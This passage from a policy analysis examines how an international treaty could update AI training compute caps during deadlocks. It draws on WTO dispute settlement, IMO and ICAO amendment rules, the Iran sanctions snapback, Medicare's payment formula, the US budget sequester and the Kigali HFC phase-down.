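Some WTO members have built a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), which took effect among 19 of them on 30 April 2020. In disputes with one another, participants promise to take appeals to three arbitrators, drawn at random from a pool of ten, instead of to the empty Appellate Body. The arbitrators' award is final. The WTO's existing rules let the two sides in a dispute choose arbitration, so the MPIA's founders did not need American consent.

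The MPIA is only a political commitment. Participants make it enforceable by concluding a separate binding agreement in each dispute, soon after the panel is set up. The first appeal, over Colombian duties on frozen fries from the EU, ended with an award in December 2022. It took 74 days, well within the 90-day limit, though the case was small.

By April 2026, the arrangement covered 61 WTO members and 60% of world trade, according to the EU diplomatic service's *EU Statements as Delivered at the Regular DSB Meeting* (2026). Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) lists China, the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom among the participants. The United States has not joined and has argued that the MPIA repeats some of the Appellate Body's worst practices.

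The MPIA therefore could not help China in the Inflation Reduction Act case. Willing states can replace a blocked institution for disputes among themselves, but they cannot bind the state that blocked it. This limit would matter more for AI than for trade because frontier developers are concentrated in a few countries. If one of those countries stayed outside a substitute body, that body might cover most of the treaty's parties and still miss much of the training the treaty was meant to control.

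The MPIA also seems unlikely to give way to a restored court soon. In December 2025, Sumana and Van den Bossche expected the Appellate Body to remain inoperative for years (*The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, 2025). WTO members had missed their own 2024 deadline for fixing the system. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026), updated in September, finds hardly any convergence since then. One of the few things members broadly agree on is to keep deciding by consensus.

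### Staffing needs its own default

Under the previous trade agreement, governments had blocked rulings against themselves. The WTO's founders removed that veto but left one over the appointment of the people who hear appeals, and a ruling under appeal cannot take effect without them. An automatic rule can still fail if it depends on a body whose members are chosen by consensus.

The same rules contain a better model. If the two sides in a dispute cannot agree within 20 days on who should sit on a panel, either can ask the WTO's Director-General to appoint the panellists. The table compares what happens when governments fail to agree at different stages.

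| Decision | Who has to agree | If they do not agree |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing panellists for a dispute | The two sides | The Director-General appoints them if either side asks |
| Adopting a panel's ruling | No agreement needed | The ruling takes effect unless every member rejects it or one side appeals |
| Filling a seat on the Appellate Body | Every member present | The seat stays empty |

This difference explains why panels could still issue rulings after appeals had stopped. Van den Bossche's first lesson for other courts is that no state should be able to block appointments indefinitely. For a standing court, he points to the International Court of Justice, whose judges need only majorities in the UN General Assembly and the Security Council, where permanent members cannot veto these appointments.

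A compute treaty could apply that lesson by keeping officials in post until their successors arrive, letting a named person fill vacancies from an agreed list after a deadline, or allowing appointment by majority vote. Whichever method the drafters choose, they should put it in the treaty itself. The Appellate Body relied on its own working procedures to let departing members finish their cases, and the United States objected that only governments could authorise this.

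The treaty also needs a rule for what happens when a body cannot act. Under the WTO's rules, a panel's ruling is suspended if an appeal cannot be heard, which benefits the government that lost. The opposite rule would make the ruling final if nobody could hear the appeal within a set time, and in October 2026 WTO members discussed making panel reports final. In the draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues, inspectors approve training above the trigger. If those inspectors were not in post, all such training would either stop or go ahead unsupervised, depending on the rule. Whichever rule the treaty adopted, states that preferred its outcome would have a reason to obstruct appointments.

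These safeguards also remove a check on the body. The United States saw the veto over appointments as a way to restrain judges who, in its view, were creating obligations without consent. States that give up such a veto will probably want tighter limits on what the body can decide in return.

The comparison with the Appellate Body has limits. A court can lose its powers when its members' terms end, but a cap of 10^24 FLOP remains legally binding even if the parties never meet again. The WTO's agreed tariffs, for example, stayed in place while its appeals court emptied. The Appellate Body's collapse is therefore weak evidence against keeping an old threshold during a deadlock. It is much stronger evidence that a deadlock could disable the inspectors, technical experts and arbitrators who would have to apply that threshold, along with any default rule that relies on such people to produce a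 new one.

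## Adopting a new value unless the parties vote it down

A WTO ruling takes effect unless every member at the meeting, including the one that won, agrees to reject it. This rule, called negative consensus, makes it almost impossible for one member to block a ruling, though under the same treaty one member can keep a judge's seat empty. A compute treaty could apply negative consensus to new thresholds, or use a milder version in which a majority or a smaller share of the parties can stop a proposal.

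### Negative consensus in trade disputes

Before 1995, under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), governments needed a consensus both to set up a dispute panel and to adopt its report. *Anatomy of the WTO Impasse* explains that this let a government accused of breaking the rules keep the case from starting, or block the report if it lost.

The WTO's founders kept consensus but changed what needs it. Under the WTO's dispute rules, four steps now go ahead unless there is a consensus to stop them:

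- Under Article 6.1, members set up a panel no later than the second meeting that has the request on its agenda.
- Under Article 16.4, they adopt a panel's report within 60 days of its circulation, unless one side appeals.
- Under Article 17.14, they adopt an appeal ruling within 30 days of its circulation.
- Under Article 22.6, they authorise the winner to retaliate within 30 days of the loser's deadline for complying.

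The government that benefits from a step would have to help stop it, so members have never rejected a ruling this way.

A dispute between Brazil and the United States illustrates the difference between the two rules. Brazil wants a panel to examine extra American duties of 25% on most of its products and a further 12.5% that followed an investigation into forced labour. Talks in September 2026 failed. On 24 November, according to the WTO, the United States objected to Brazil's request, which was enough to block the panel because the request was being considered for the first time. If Brazil asks again, members must set up the panel unless everyone present, including Brazil, opposes it. Brazil can call a special meeting for this purpose within 15 days. The American objection can therefore only delay the panel, although the United States could still appeal an unfavourable ruling to the Appellate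 Body, which has no members.

All four steps are yes-or-no decisions. When governments disagree about a quantity, an arbitrator can settle it under WTO rules. If members do not approve the time that a losing government proposes for complying, the two sides have 45 days to agree on a period. If they fail, an arbitrator sets one, normally no longer than 15 months. If the losing government disputes the amount of retaliation, an arbitrator decides whether it matches the harm, and both sides must accept the decision.

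Negative consensus alone is a poor way to choose a quantity such as a compute threshold. Suppose a cautious state wants a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a permissive state wants 10^26, and each can propose a cap that takes effect unless both reject it. The cautious state would propose 10^24 and get it. The permissive state would then propose 10^26 and get that, and the cap would keep changing with each new proposal. A treaty with strict negative consensus therefore needs a proposer that is not a party, or a formula that limits what a party can propose.

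### How many objections stop a proposal

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, uses a milder rule. Once its Council, a body of 36 elected states, has adopted a change, the change takes effect unless a majority of all member states register their disapproval, which appears never to have happened. ICAO manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices in 19 annexes to its founding treaty, and a new standard or practice typically takes about two years to develop.

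Governments have little need to organise a majority against a standard they dislike, because each can opt out of it. Under ICAO's *International Standards and Recommended Practices*, a state must either follow a standard or notify ICAO of how its practice differs. Airlines at least know what to expect from such a notice. Under a compute cap, other states would learn from a similar notice that a large training run was going ahead, but the notice would not stop it.

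The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a similar rule after an older one failed. Changes to its early treaties took effect only after a share of the parties, usually two-thirds, formally accepted them. Between 1966 and 1973, governments adopted six sets of amendments to the 1960 treaty on safety at sea, but none received enough acceptances to take effect, according to IMO's *Conventions*. Later treaties use tacit acceptance, under which silence counts as agreement. Amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months.

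The IMO describes a two-stage process for amending MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships. First, two-thirds of the parties voting must adopt the amendment. It then counts as accepted after at least ten months, unless objections come from a third of the parties or from parties whose merchant fleets make up half of world tonnage. The amendment takes effect six months after acceptance and binds every party except those that objected.

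Tacit acceptance works well against delays caused by neglect. Under the old rule, a government that had no objection but never completed the paperwork had the same effect as an opponent. A compute treaty could let every party keep its veto and still avoid this problem by providing that a new threshold takes effect unless a party objects in writing within 90 days. This would help with updates that nobody opposes, but would not resolve a real disagreement.

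The EU adopted a reversed vote during its debt crisis to make penalties for excessive budget deficits harder to avoid. Finance ministers had previously needed a qualified majority, a large majority weighted by population, to impose a penalty. After the reform, they needed that majority to reject or change a penalty that the European Commission recommended.

In 2016, ministers found that Spain and Portugal had done too little about their deficits. EUbusiness reported that the Commission then had 20 days to recommend fines, which were supposed to be 0.2% of GDP, and ministers had ten days to respond. The Commission recommended a fine of zero. Transparency International EU's *Fudging the Eurozone budget rules* pointed out that ministers would now need a qualified majority to raise it. This rule was meant to stop lenient ministers from overturning a tough proposal, but it also made the zero fine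 harder to overturn, and ministers left it in place.

| Organisation | What takes effect automatically | Objections needed to stop it | Must an objector comply? | Known blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTO | Panels, rulings and retaliation | Every member present | Yes | No ruling |
| ICAO | Changes to annexes | A majority of member states | No, if it notifies a difference | Apparently none |
| IMO (MARPOL) | Amendments that two-thirds of voting parties have adopted | A third of parties, or parties with half of world tonnage | No | None mentioned in the IMO's guide |
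| EU | Sanctions the Commission recommends | A qualified majority of ministers | Yes | None in 2016, when the proposed fine was zero |

Opponents can also stop a proposal before it reaches the stage at which silence counts as agreement, so this record may understate how much objections matter once a treaty has reversed the vote.

### How opponents stopped shipping's net-zero rules

In April 2025, IMO members approved a draft net-zero framework, which would set yearly limits on emissions from ships' fuel and charge ships that exceeded them. They planned to adopt it that October. After adoption, opponents, led by the United States and Saudi Arabia, would have needed the support of a third of the parties, or of parties with half the world's shipping tonnage, to stop it.

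At the October meeting, some governments proposed using MARPOL's other procedure, explicit acceptance, under which the framework could not take effect until governments formally accepted it. *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), by the shipping industry association BIMCO, explains that the draft contained fixed dates that began right after the tacit acceptance period. Under explicit acceptance, the framework might have taken effect years late, after some of its deadlines had passed, or never. Tacit acceptance had been the norm for 50 years, but the treaty did not require it.

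Members never voted on which procedure to use. ENGINE, a marine fuel news service, reported that Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the meeting and members agreed to a one-year delay by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. The delay required only a simple majority, whereas adopting the framework would have required two-thirds of those voting. Only the 108 parties to the relevant part of MARPOL could vote on the framework, but 127 states voted or abstained on the delay.

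The delay lasted longer than a year. In spring 2026, the United States again called for explicit acceptance, this time with Russian support, according to ENGINE. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reports that the IMO had reserved 4 December for resuming the adjourned session but gave the day to its regular committee instead. The committee agreed on the outline of a new text, which would take effect in 2029 rather than 2027. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) notes that the text leaves the emission targets open and would let companies invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying into a common fund.

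IMO Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez defended the decision not to force a vote, arguing that acting at the expense of unity could complicate later work on guidelines, verification and certification (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). This is a serious argument because governments have to enforce the rules on their own ships. But avoiding a vote to preserve unity also gives a determined minority a good reason to keep threatening disunity.

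A compute treaty could close some of these gaps by specifying a single acceptance procedure and applying the same voting rule to delaying a new threshold as to rejecting it. Better still, it could let the new threshold take effect without a meeting, so that the parties could not delay it by adjourning.

### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

The UN Security Council went further in 2015 and reversed the effect of its veto. Iran had agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the EU to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from UN sanctions. Western governments wanted a way to restore the sanctions if Iran broke its commitments, but a new sanctions resolution would need nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and Russia or China could veto it as permanent members.

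Resolution 2231, which the Council adopted unanimously, got around this by putting the opposite question to a vote. The text appears in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), and the procedure, known as snapback, has three steps:

1. A state that takes part in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by another participant.
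2. Within 30 days, the Council votes on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If no member has submitted one after ten days, the Council's president must do so.
3. If the Council does not adopt that resolution, the old sanctions apply again after the thirtieth day.

A permanent member that wanted sanctions back could now veto continued relief, while Russia and China could not use their vetoes to stop sanctions from returning. Similarly, the Council treated a joint commission's recommendations on certain nuclear trade with Iran as approved unless it rejected them within five working days.

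The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding its limits the following year. On 28 August 2025, France, Germany and Britain notified the Council. They cited a stockpile of more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the agreed limit, according to Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025). They had offered to postpone the sanctions if Iran restored inspectors' access, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States.

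South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, submitted the required resolution. Mishra reports in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* that only Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan voted on 19 September to continue the relief. Nine members voted against and two abstained. On 26 September, Russia and China proposed a six-month extension of the deal, and every member voted as before. Both resolutions fell short of the nine votes needed to pass, so no member had to use a veto. Under the original resolution's terms, the sanctions returned on 28 September.

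The sanctions returned because the Security Council had to vote to stop them rather than to impose them. If the three European governments had needed a new sanctions resolution, they might have found nine votes, but Russia and China would almost certainly have vetoed it.

### Two legal views of the snapback

Russia and China refused to accept that the sanctions had returned. Together with Iran, they maintain that the European notification was void and that the sanctions ended for good when Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal's formal adoption. Sedehi's *UN Sanctions on Iran* sets out their three main arguments.

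They argue first that the Europeans skipped the deal's dispute procedure. That procedure sends a complaint to a joint commission for 15 days, then to foreign ministers for 15 more, then to an advisory board, and only then to the Security Council. The Europeans had started the process in 2020, but the commission never met and the later steps never took place. The Europeans had themselves once rejected Iran's reasons for exceeding its limits because Iran had not completed the same procedure.

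They also accuse the Europeans of bad faith for going ahead even though Iran had reached an agreement with international nuclear inspectors on 9 September 2025. Finally, they argue that the Europeans cannot enforce the deal because, after the American withdrawal, they failed to deliver the economic benefits they had promised. The International Court of Justice has generally been cautious about arguments that a government's own broken promises bar it from enforcing a deal.

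The European case rests on the wording of the resolution. Britain's ambassador told the Council that a participating state only has to notify it of what the state believes is significant non-performance. *Snapback*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, agrees that the Europeans were fully within their rights, because Iran, Russia and China had accepted this procedure in 2015.

The Europeans seem to have the better reading of the text. Resolution 2231 only "encourages" participants to use the deal's dispute procedure, whereas it makes the 30-day countdown depend on a notification. But the opposing argument has some basis, because the deal is annexed to the resolution, and no court has settled the question.

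The disagreement has weakened the sanctions. The committee that oversees them works by consensus, so Russia or China can stop it from adding a company to the list, examining a violation or even adopting an agenda. They can also block the return of the expert panel that used to investigate breaches. Sedehi expects some governments to cite the legal dispute as a reason not to enforce the sanctions at all. The UN committee's website lists the sanctions as back in force, and Russia has asked for the notice to be removed.

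RUSI says it is apparently unprecedented for two permanent members to refuse to accept the outcome of a Council vote. It also notes that most of the economic pressure on Iran came from American rather than UN sanctions, so even full compliance might have changed less than the legal fight suggests.

A similar dispute over a compute cap could leave inspectors with two competing caps. Suppose the cap falls automatically from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP and one major state insists that the procedure was invalid. Its developers could then carry out training runs that it considers legal and other parties consider violations. To reduce this risk, the treaty should specify whether the parties must complete any other procedure before a new cap takes effect, name one official to publish the cap in force, and give inspectors authority to apply it without a new vote. A powerful state could still refuse to comply,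 but it would have a weaker legal excuse.

### A draft rule for a compute threshold

For a cap, a treaty could combine features of these systems as follows:

- **Proposal:** By 1 March each year, the treaty's secretariat proposes a new cap, using a published method and data that every party can check. If it misses the date, any party may submit the figure that the method produces.
- **Limit:** The proposal may not raise or lower the existing cap by more than a factor of three.
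- **Deadline:** The parties have 90 days to object in writing. Silence counts as acceptance.
- **Block:** The proposal fails if a third of the parties object. The old cap then stays in force, and the secretariat must make a different proposal within six months.
- **Effect:** Otherwise the new cap takes effect six months after the deadline, without a meeting or further vote, and binds the objectors too.

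The duty to propose addresses the EU's problem, because reversing the voting rule achieves little if the only body that can make a proposal prefers not to. The 90-day period gives governments time to consult their legislatures, and the six-month delay gives developers time to change their plans. A treaty would still need a separate rule for training runs already under way.

Drafters might also want an equivalent of the IMO's tonnage test, so that the states with the most AI chips could block a change. This would make those states more willing to sign. But the United States probably has more than half of the world's AI chips, in which case a test set at half would give it a veto by itself.

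The parties could accept more lenient terms for a trigger. A party that objected to a new trigger might keep using the old one for a year, as long as it continued to report training runs above the old level. Other states would lose some information, but the exception would not by itself permit any training that the treaty prohibits.

### Does this give too much power to the proposer?

One objection to such rules is that they favour whoever writes the proposal. Under negative consensus, the proposer does not have to satisfy anyone else, whereas under consensus it has to offer something that every party prefers to the existing threshold.

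A small example makes it possible to measure the difference. Suppose five states want caps of 10^23, 10^24, 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, and the present cap is 10^27. Each state judges caps as in the two-state example, and it objects only if a proposal would leave it worse off. The lowest cap that can get through depends on how many objections the treaty requires:

| Objections needed to stop a proposal | Lowest cap that gets through |
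|---|---|
| One | 10^27, no change |
| Two | 10^25 |
| Three | 10^23 |
| Four | 10^21 |
| All five | 10^19 |

If blocking a proposal takes two objections, a proposal of 10^25 succeeds. Only the state that wants 10^27 would object, because the state that wants 10^26 finds 10^25 and 10^27 equally acceptable. If blocking takes three objections, a majority, the most cautious state can get its first choice, 10^23, even though the state in the middle gains nothing. Romer and Rosenthal's school officials had the same advantage.

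Defenders of this rule can correctly reply that a veto also confers power, since a party that likes how a frozen cap loosens can refuse every proposal. But this only shows that any rule gives someone an advantage. It does not justify giving the proposer such a large one.

Limiting the size of each change is a better answer. In the five-state example, a proposer who could lower the cap only threefold could not cut it from 10^27 to 10^23 in one step, even if blocking a change required all five states. Repeated cuts could still add up to a large change, however. Four successive threefold cuts would make the cap 81 times lower, so the parties need a realistic way to stop a series of changes as well as a single one.

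A treaty could also have a body other than the parties propose the new threshold, so that no party can simply propose the value it prefers. At the WTO, judges write the rulings, which take effect unless governments reject them by consensus. The United States could not stop rulings by the Appellate Body, which the USTR accused of chronically breaking members' rules, so it blocked appointments to that body instead. A state that has no reasonable way to defeat a proposed threshold may likewise attack the body that proposes it.

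The evidence therefore favours a rule that makes blocking a change difficult but possible, such as requiring objections from a third of the parties, over strict negative consensus. Such a rule is still hard to apply in a treaty led by two powerful states, as the United States and China would lead the one drafted by Scher and colleagues. If only those two vote, the treaty can require either one objection, which gives each a veto, or two, which lets each impose its proposals on the other. With more parties voting, the treaty could, for example, let either leading state block a change if a quarter of the other parties joined it. Neither could then freeze the cap alone, but both would have to accept that they could lose a vote on how they develop AI.

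## Lowering the threshold on a schedule unless a vote halts it

Even if silence counts as consent, somebody still has to propose each new threshold. The parties could instead agree on all future thresholds when they sign the treaty, by having the threshold fall by a fixed factor every year unless a vote stops it.

Lowering the threshold on a schedule may only preserve the original bargain. If better methods make training three times as efficient each year, a cap that falls by two-thirds each year keeps the permitted capability where the parties first set it, so a state that accepted that level makes no new concession. The schedule also means that a state wanting a looser limit has to win a vote, whereas under a frozen cap it only has to refuse every proposal.

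Most proposals for AI treaties rely on regular reviews rather than scheduled cuts. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found suggested thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP and broad agreement that the number would need revising. Under one proposal, the parties would meet at least once a year to revise it. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, thought revisions might be necessary every couple of months. Governments that cannot agree on a number in a year are unlikely to agree on one in two months. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a lasting change needs the approval of both the United States and China, so a deadlock between them leaves the cap at 10^24 FLOP.

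### The formula

The cap after t years is the starting cap divided by g^t, where g is the yearly gain in training efficiency. With a starting cap of 10^24 FLOP and a threefold gain, the cap is 3.3 x 10^23 after one year, 1.1 x 10^23 after two, 3.7 x 10^22 after three and 1.2 x 10^22 after four.

Sixteen H100 chips, the largest cluster that the draft leaves outside monitored facilities, can perform 1.2 x 10^22 FLOP in about nine days. When the treaty starts, someone secretly using such a cluster would need about two years to reach the cap. After four years of cuts, they could exceed it in a fortnight. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if efficiency keeps tripling each year, the size of cluster that inspectors must monitor also falls threefold a year. Sixteen chips would become about five after one year and less than one after three.

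The parties must also choose g in advance, although estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. The table shows what happens after four years if they assume a threefold gain but the true rate differs. The third column gives the computation that would have produced the same capability when the treaty began.

| True gain per year | Cap needed to hold capability constant | What the scheduled cap of 1.2 x 10^22 permits | Compared with the original bargain |
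|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 2.0 x 10^23 | 6.3 x 10^22 | 16 times tighter |
| 2x | 6.3 x 10^22 | 2.0 x 10^23 | 5 times tighter |
| 3x | 1.2 x 10^22 | 10^24 | The same |
| 10x | 10^20 | 1.2 x 10^26 | About 120 times looser |

At a tenfold gain, the schedule lowers the threshold far too slowly to keep up, but a frozen threshold would do much worse, becoming 10,000 times looser. At a twofold gain, the schedule rules out capability that the parties had agreed to allow.

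The 1.5x row could apply if the treaty's own limits on research halved the yearly gain from 3x. A schedule that still cut the threshold threefold each year would then offset progress that those limits had already prevented. Drafters should therefore base g on the progress they expect under the treaty, which may be well below the historical rate or above it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that AI may automate intellectual work such as efficiency research relatively early, which could push the gain above threefold.

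Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. A smooth schedule would lag after a discovery like that.

The treaty could correct g every few years, but the parties would first have to agree on how to measure it. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimated that the computation needed for image recognition halved every 7.7 months for models that labelled 60% of images correctly, and every 0.7 months for models that labelled 88% correctly. A correction clause therefore has to name the test and the score, or each party will pick the ones that suit it.

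Even a schedule that lowers the threshold exactly as fast as training methods improve doesn't offset the falling price of chips. *Certified Safe* (2024) projected that a model with the capabilities then associated with 10^26 FLOP, which cost over $150 million to train, would cost $1 million by 2028. Under such a schedule, the best permitted model stays equally capable, but more developers can afford to train it.

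### Choices for the drafter

Cutting the threshold threefold once a year is equivalent to cutting it by about 9% every month. Yearly steps give developers a reason to rush large runs into the last weeks before each cut, and give opponents an obvious date to organise around. Monthly steps largely avoid both problems, but voting on each one would create twelve chances a year to stop the schedule. A treaty could use monthly steps and allow one vote a year on whether the next twelve go ahead.

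A published schedule gives developers years of notice. Runs that start under one cap and end under a lower one are harder to handle, and the longest runs may soon last nine months. The draft already requires inspectors to approve large runs in writing, so the cap in force on the date of approval could apply to the whole run, provided the developer finishes within a stated period. Without that deadline, developers could collect approvals early and use them years later.

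Models already trained are harder to deal with. After one year of cuts, the cap would be 3.3 x 10^23 FLOP, and a model that a company had lawfully trained with 8 x 10^23 FLOP would be well over it. *The Closing Window* argues that other states could probably never verify that every copy of a model was gone, so ordering the company to delete it would achieve little. The treaty would have to let the company keep the model.

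But a falling cap is less effective if developers can still fine-tune older models. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning a model typically takes less than 1% of the computation used to train it originally. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, that is less than 10^22 FLOP, which the schedule would still permit after four years. The draft's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models would also have to fall. Otherwise, after a little over two years, a developer could use more computation to improve an old model than to train a new one.

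The schedule also needs a floor. The draft's trigger of 10^22 FLOP is a natural choice, because models trained at that scale have so far appeared harmless and hobbyists are unlikely to cross it by accident. A lower cap would also prohibit training that nobody has to report. The cap would reach 10^22 FLOP after about four years and two months. It would then be frozen again and, in effect, start to loosen, so the parties have about that long to find another way to limit dangerous training.

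### Medicare's payment formula

American law has used automatic cuts where lawmakers expected to disagree, and two of these cuts have long records. One applied to the set fees that Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, pays doctors. From 1997, a formula called the Sustainable Growth Rate tied a target for total spending on doctors to economic growth. If spending exceeded the target, fees were supposed to fall until the programme had recovered the excess.

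Fees fell once, by 4.8% in 2002. After that, Congress overrode every cut. The Congressional Research Service's *The Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) and Medicare Physician Payments* (2015) lists 17 override laws between 2003 and 2014, five of them for 2010 alone. They lasted from one month to two years. Three times, Congress let an override expire before passing the next one, and one of those times it had to restore the fees retroactively.

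Each override made the next cut harder to accept. The original law limited changes in fees to 7% a year, so after a few overrides the programme would have needed more than ten years of cuts to recover the excess spending. From 2006, Congress wrote its overrides so that when one expired, fees would drop at once to where they would have been without it. Official budget forecasters had to assume this drop, which made each delay seem to cost little. The cuts due in January 2012, 2013 and 2014 were 27.4%, 26.5% and 20.1%, and Congress stopped all three.

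Repeal looked expensive for the same reason. In July 2012, the Congressional Budget Office put the ten-year cost of freezing fees instead of cutting them at $273 billion. By February 2013 it had lowered its estimate to $138 billion because health spending had slowed. Brookings' *Three cheers for logrolling* called even the lower figure an artifact of budget accounting, since there was almost no chance that Congress would allow the cuts. President Obama signed the repeal on 16 April 2015 (Hahn and Blom 2015, *The Medicare Access and CHIP Reauthorization Act of 2015*), two weeks after another cut of 21% had come due. By then the 17 overrides had cost about $150 billion, according to Relias Media's *Congress repeals sustainable growth rate*.

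The formula may have held fees down somewhat. Under the overrides, fees stayed flat or rose by at most 2.2% at a time, and doctors who had to lobby against a 20% cut were badly placed to demand a large increase. But the formula had a basic flaw. As the Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Physician Payment Updates and the Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) System* notes, it cut fees for all doctors equally, so a doctor could not avoid a cut by ordering fewer procedures.

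### The budget sequester

In 2011, Congress set up a committee of its own members to find at least $1.5 trillion in savings over ten years. If Congress enacted less than $1.2 trillion of these savings, automatic spending cuts known as the sequester would begin in January 2013. The cuts were supposed to frighten both parties into a deal, but they did not reach one. Congress then postponed the start to 1 March 2013 and reduced the first year's cuts by $24 billion, but the rest went ahead.

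So the sequester, unlike most of the Medicare cuts, took effect. It also lowered the legal caps on annual spending for later years, but Congress raised those caps in four successive laws. The table adds up the increases for defence and other programmes, as reported in the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act* (2019).

| Law | Budget years | Total increase in the caps |
|---|---|---|
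| Bipartisan Budget Act of 2013 | 2014 and 2015 | $62 billion |
| Bipartisan Budget Act of 2015 | 2016 and 2017 | $80 billion |
| Bipartisan Budget Act of 2018 | 2018 and 2019 | $296 billion |
| Bipartisan Budget Act of 2019 | 2020 and 2021 | $321 billion |

The total is about $760 billion. Congress raised the caps even though such a law normally needs 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. The Congressional Research Service's *Increasing the BCA Spending Limits* shows that Congress at first paid for the relief, with other provisions of the 2013 and 2015 laws saving at least as much as the higher caps cost. But in 2018, the higher caps added $290 billion to projected spending and the other provisions saved only $38 billion.

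Exemptions did even more damage. The law let Congress exceed the caps for emergencies, overseas military operations and other purposes, and the Senate Budget Committee's *Budget Roundup* puts spending through these exemptions at nearly $1 trillion, on top of the negotiated increases. An AI treaty could have the same weakness. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets its technical body authorise training above the cap for purposes such as medicine and self-driving vehicles, and as the cap falls, developers will have more reason to claim that their projects serve those purposes.

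Congress kept one part of the sequester, the automatic cuts to certain benefit programmes. These were due to end in 2021, but by 2019 Congress had extended them to 2029, partly to offset the higher caps. They were easier to accept because they exempted Social Security and Medicaid and took no more than 2% from Medicare.

### Why most countries have kept to the HFC steps

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners, warm the climate strongly. In 2016, the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, agreed in Kigali to reduce HFCs on a fixed schedule. Richer countries began in 2019 and must be 85% below their baselines by 2036. Most developing countries froze their use in 2024 and must be 10% below their baselines in 2029 and 80% below by 2045. A smaller group, including India, starts with a freeze in 2028.

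The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties have met their first targets, and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2025) puts the EU's 2024 consumption at 76% below its baseline and China's at 7% below. The environmental campaign group EIA (2025) found that 14 of the 122 countries with data were above their baselines. The excesses that the Ozone Secretariat lists for 2024 range from 0.01% in Eritrea to 139% in Uganda.

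The early steps were gentle because most developing countries' baselines include an allowance for older coolants that they were already phasing out, which left many of them room to increase their HFC use. EIA complains that 82% of the national plans approved so far let HFC use keep rising until at least 2029, despite the freeze, so those countries have yet to face a real test. The data are also imperfect. At their meeting in November 2026, the parties discussed a persistent gap between the HFC-23 emissions that countries report and the amount that scientists observe in the atmosphere.

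Even so, the contrast with Medicare is sharp, and much of it comes from the design. Each country has its own baseline and can meet its target by its own efforts, whereas a doctor's fees depended on what every other doctor did. Substitutes already existed for many uses of HFCs. Developing countries also get help to switch, and the parties agreed at the November meeting on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The schedule leaves little room for delay. An industry guide, *Kigali Amendment*, describes a technology review every five years and a possible two-year delay for the countries that start in 2028, if demand in certain sectors grows fast enough.

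Under a compute cap, algorithmic progress would substitute for the lost compute. If the threshold falls only as fast as algorithms improve, a developer can still train a model as good as last year's. But AI developers compete to build something better, whereas a refrigerator company is satisfied if a new coolant works as well as the old one. And if the treaty's limits on research work, the algorithmic progress needed to replace the compute will come late or not at all.

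A cap that falls to a third of its level each year drops by more than 85% within two years, while richer countries have seventeen years to cut HFCs by 85%.

### Is the halting vote a safety valve?

A treaty needs a way to stop a schedule that turns out to be wrong. If the true gain is 1.5x a year, a schedule that lowers the threshold threefold each year will soon prohibit training that nobody meant to prohibit, and a state with no legal way to stop it may leave the treaty. But the American cases suggest that people will use a halting vote whenever a cut hurts, whether or not the schedule is wrong.

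Requiring a demanding majority to halt the schedule would protect it less than it seems. If a halt needed the consent of both the United States and China, either government could keep the schedule going alone, whereas no single party in Congress could keep the spending caps in place once enough members wanted relief. But both governments may well want a halt at the same time, because developers in both countries would be pressing for one. The Senate's 60-vote requirement did not save the caps, because both parties had programmes they wanted to protect.

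The rule for what happens after a halt matters more. Suppose the cap falls to 3.3 x 10^23 after the first year and the parties then halt two steps. If the cap must return to its original path in the fourth year, it has to fall 27-fold at once, to 1.2 x 10^22. The parties would almost certainly halt that step too, as Congress did with its 20% cuts. If the schedule instead resumes from where it stopped, the cap falls threefold to 1.1 x 10^23. It stays nine times higher than planned, but the parties might accept that step.

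The treaty should therefore let each halt cancel only one year's cut, which would not be made up later, and forbid two halts in a row. It could also require the technical body to publish its estimate of that year's algorithmic progress before the vote. The parties could ignore the estimate, but only openly. Under these limits, the cap would still fall at least ninefold in four years, compared with 81-fold if there were no halts. A ninefold fall would offset algorithmic progress of about 1.7x a year, which is less than most estimates of the historical rate but perhaps enough if the research limits worked well.

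Without such limits, repeated halting votes would probably make the schedule ineffective. Developers who expected a halt every year would buy chips for runs that the schedule prohibits, and would then have a large investment to protect when the parties voted. Yet even if the parties halted the schedule every year, the threshold would stay where it was, just as it would in a deadlock under the ordinary rule of consent.

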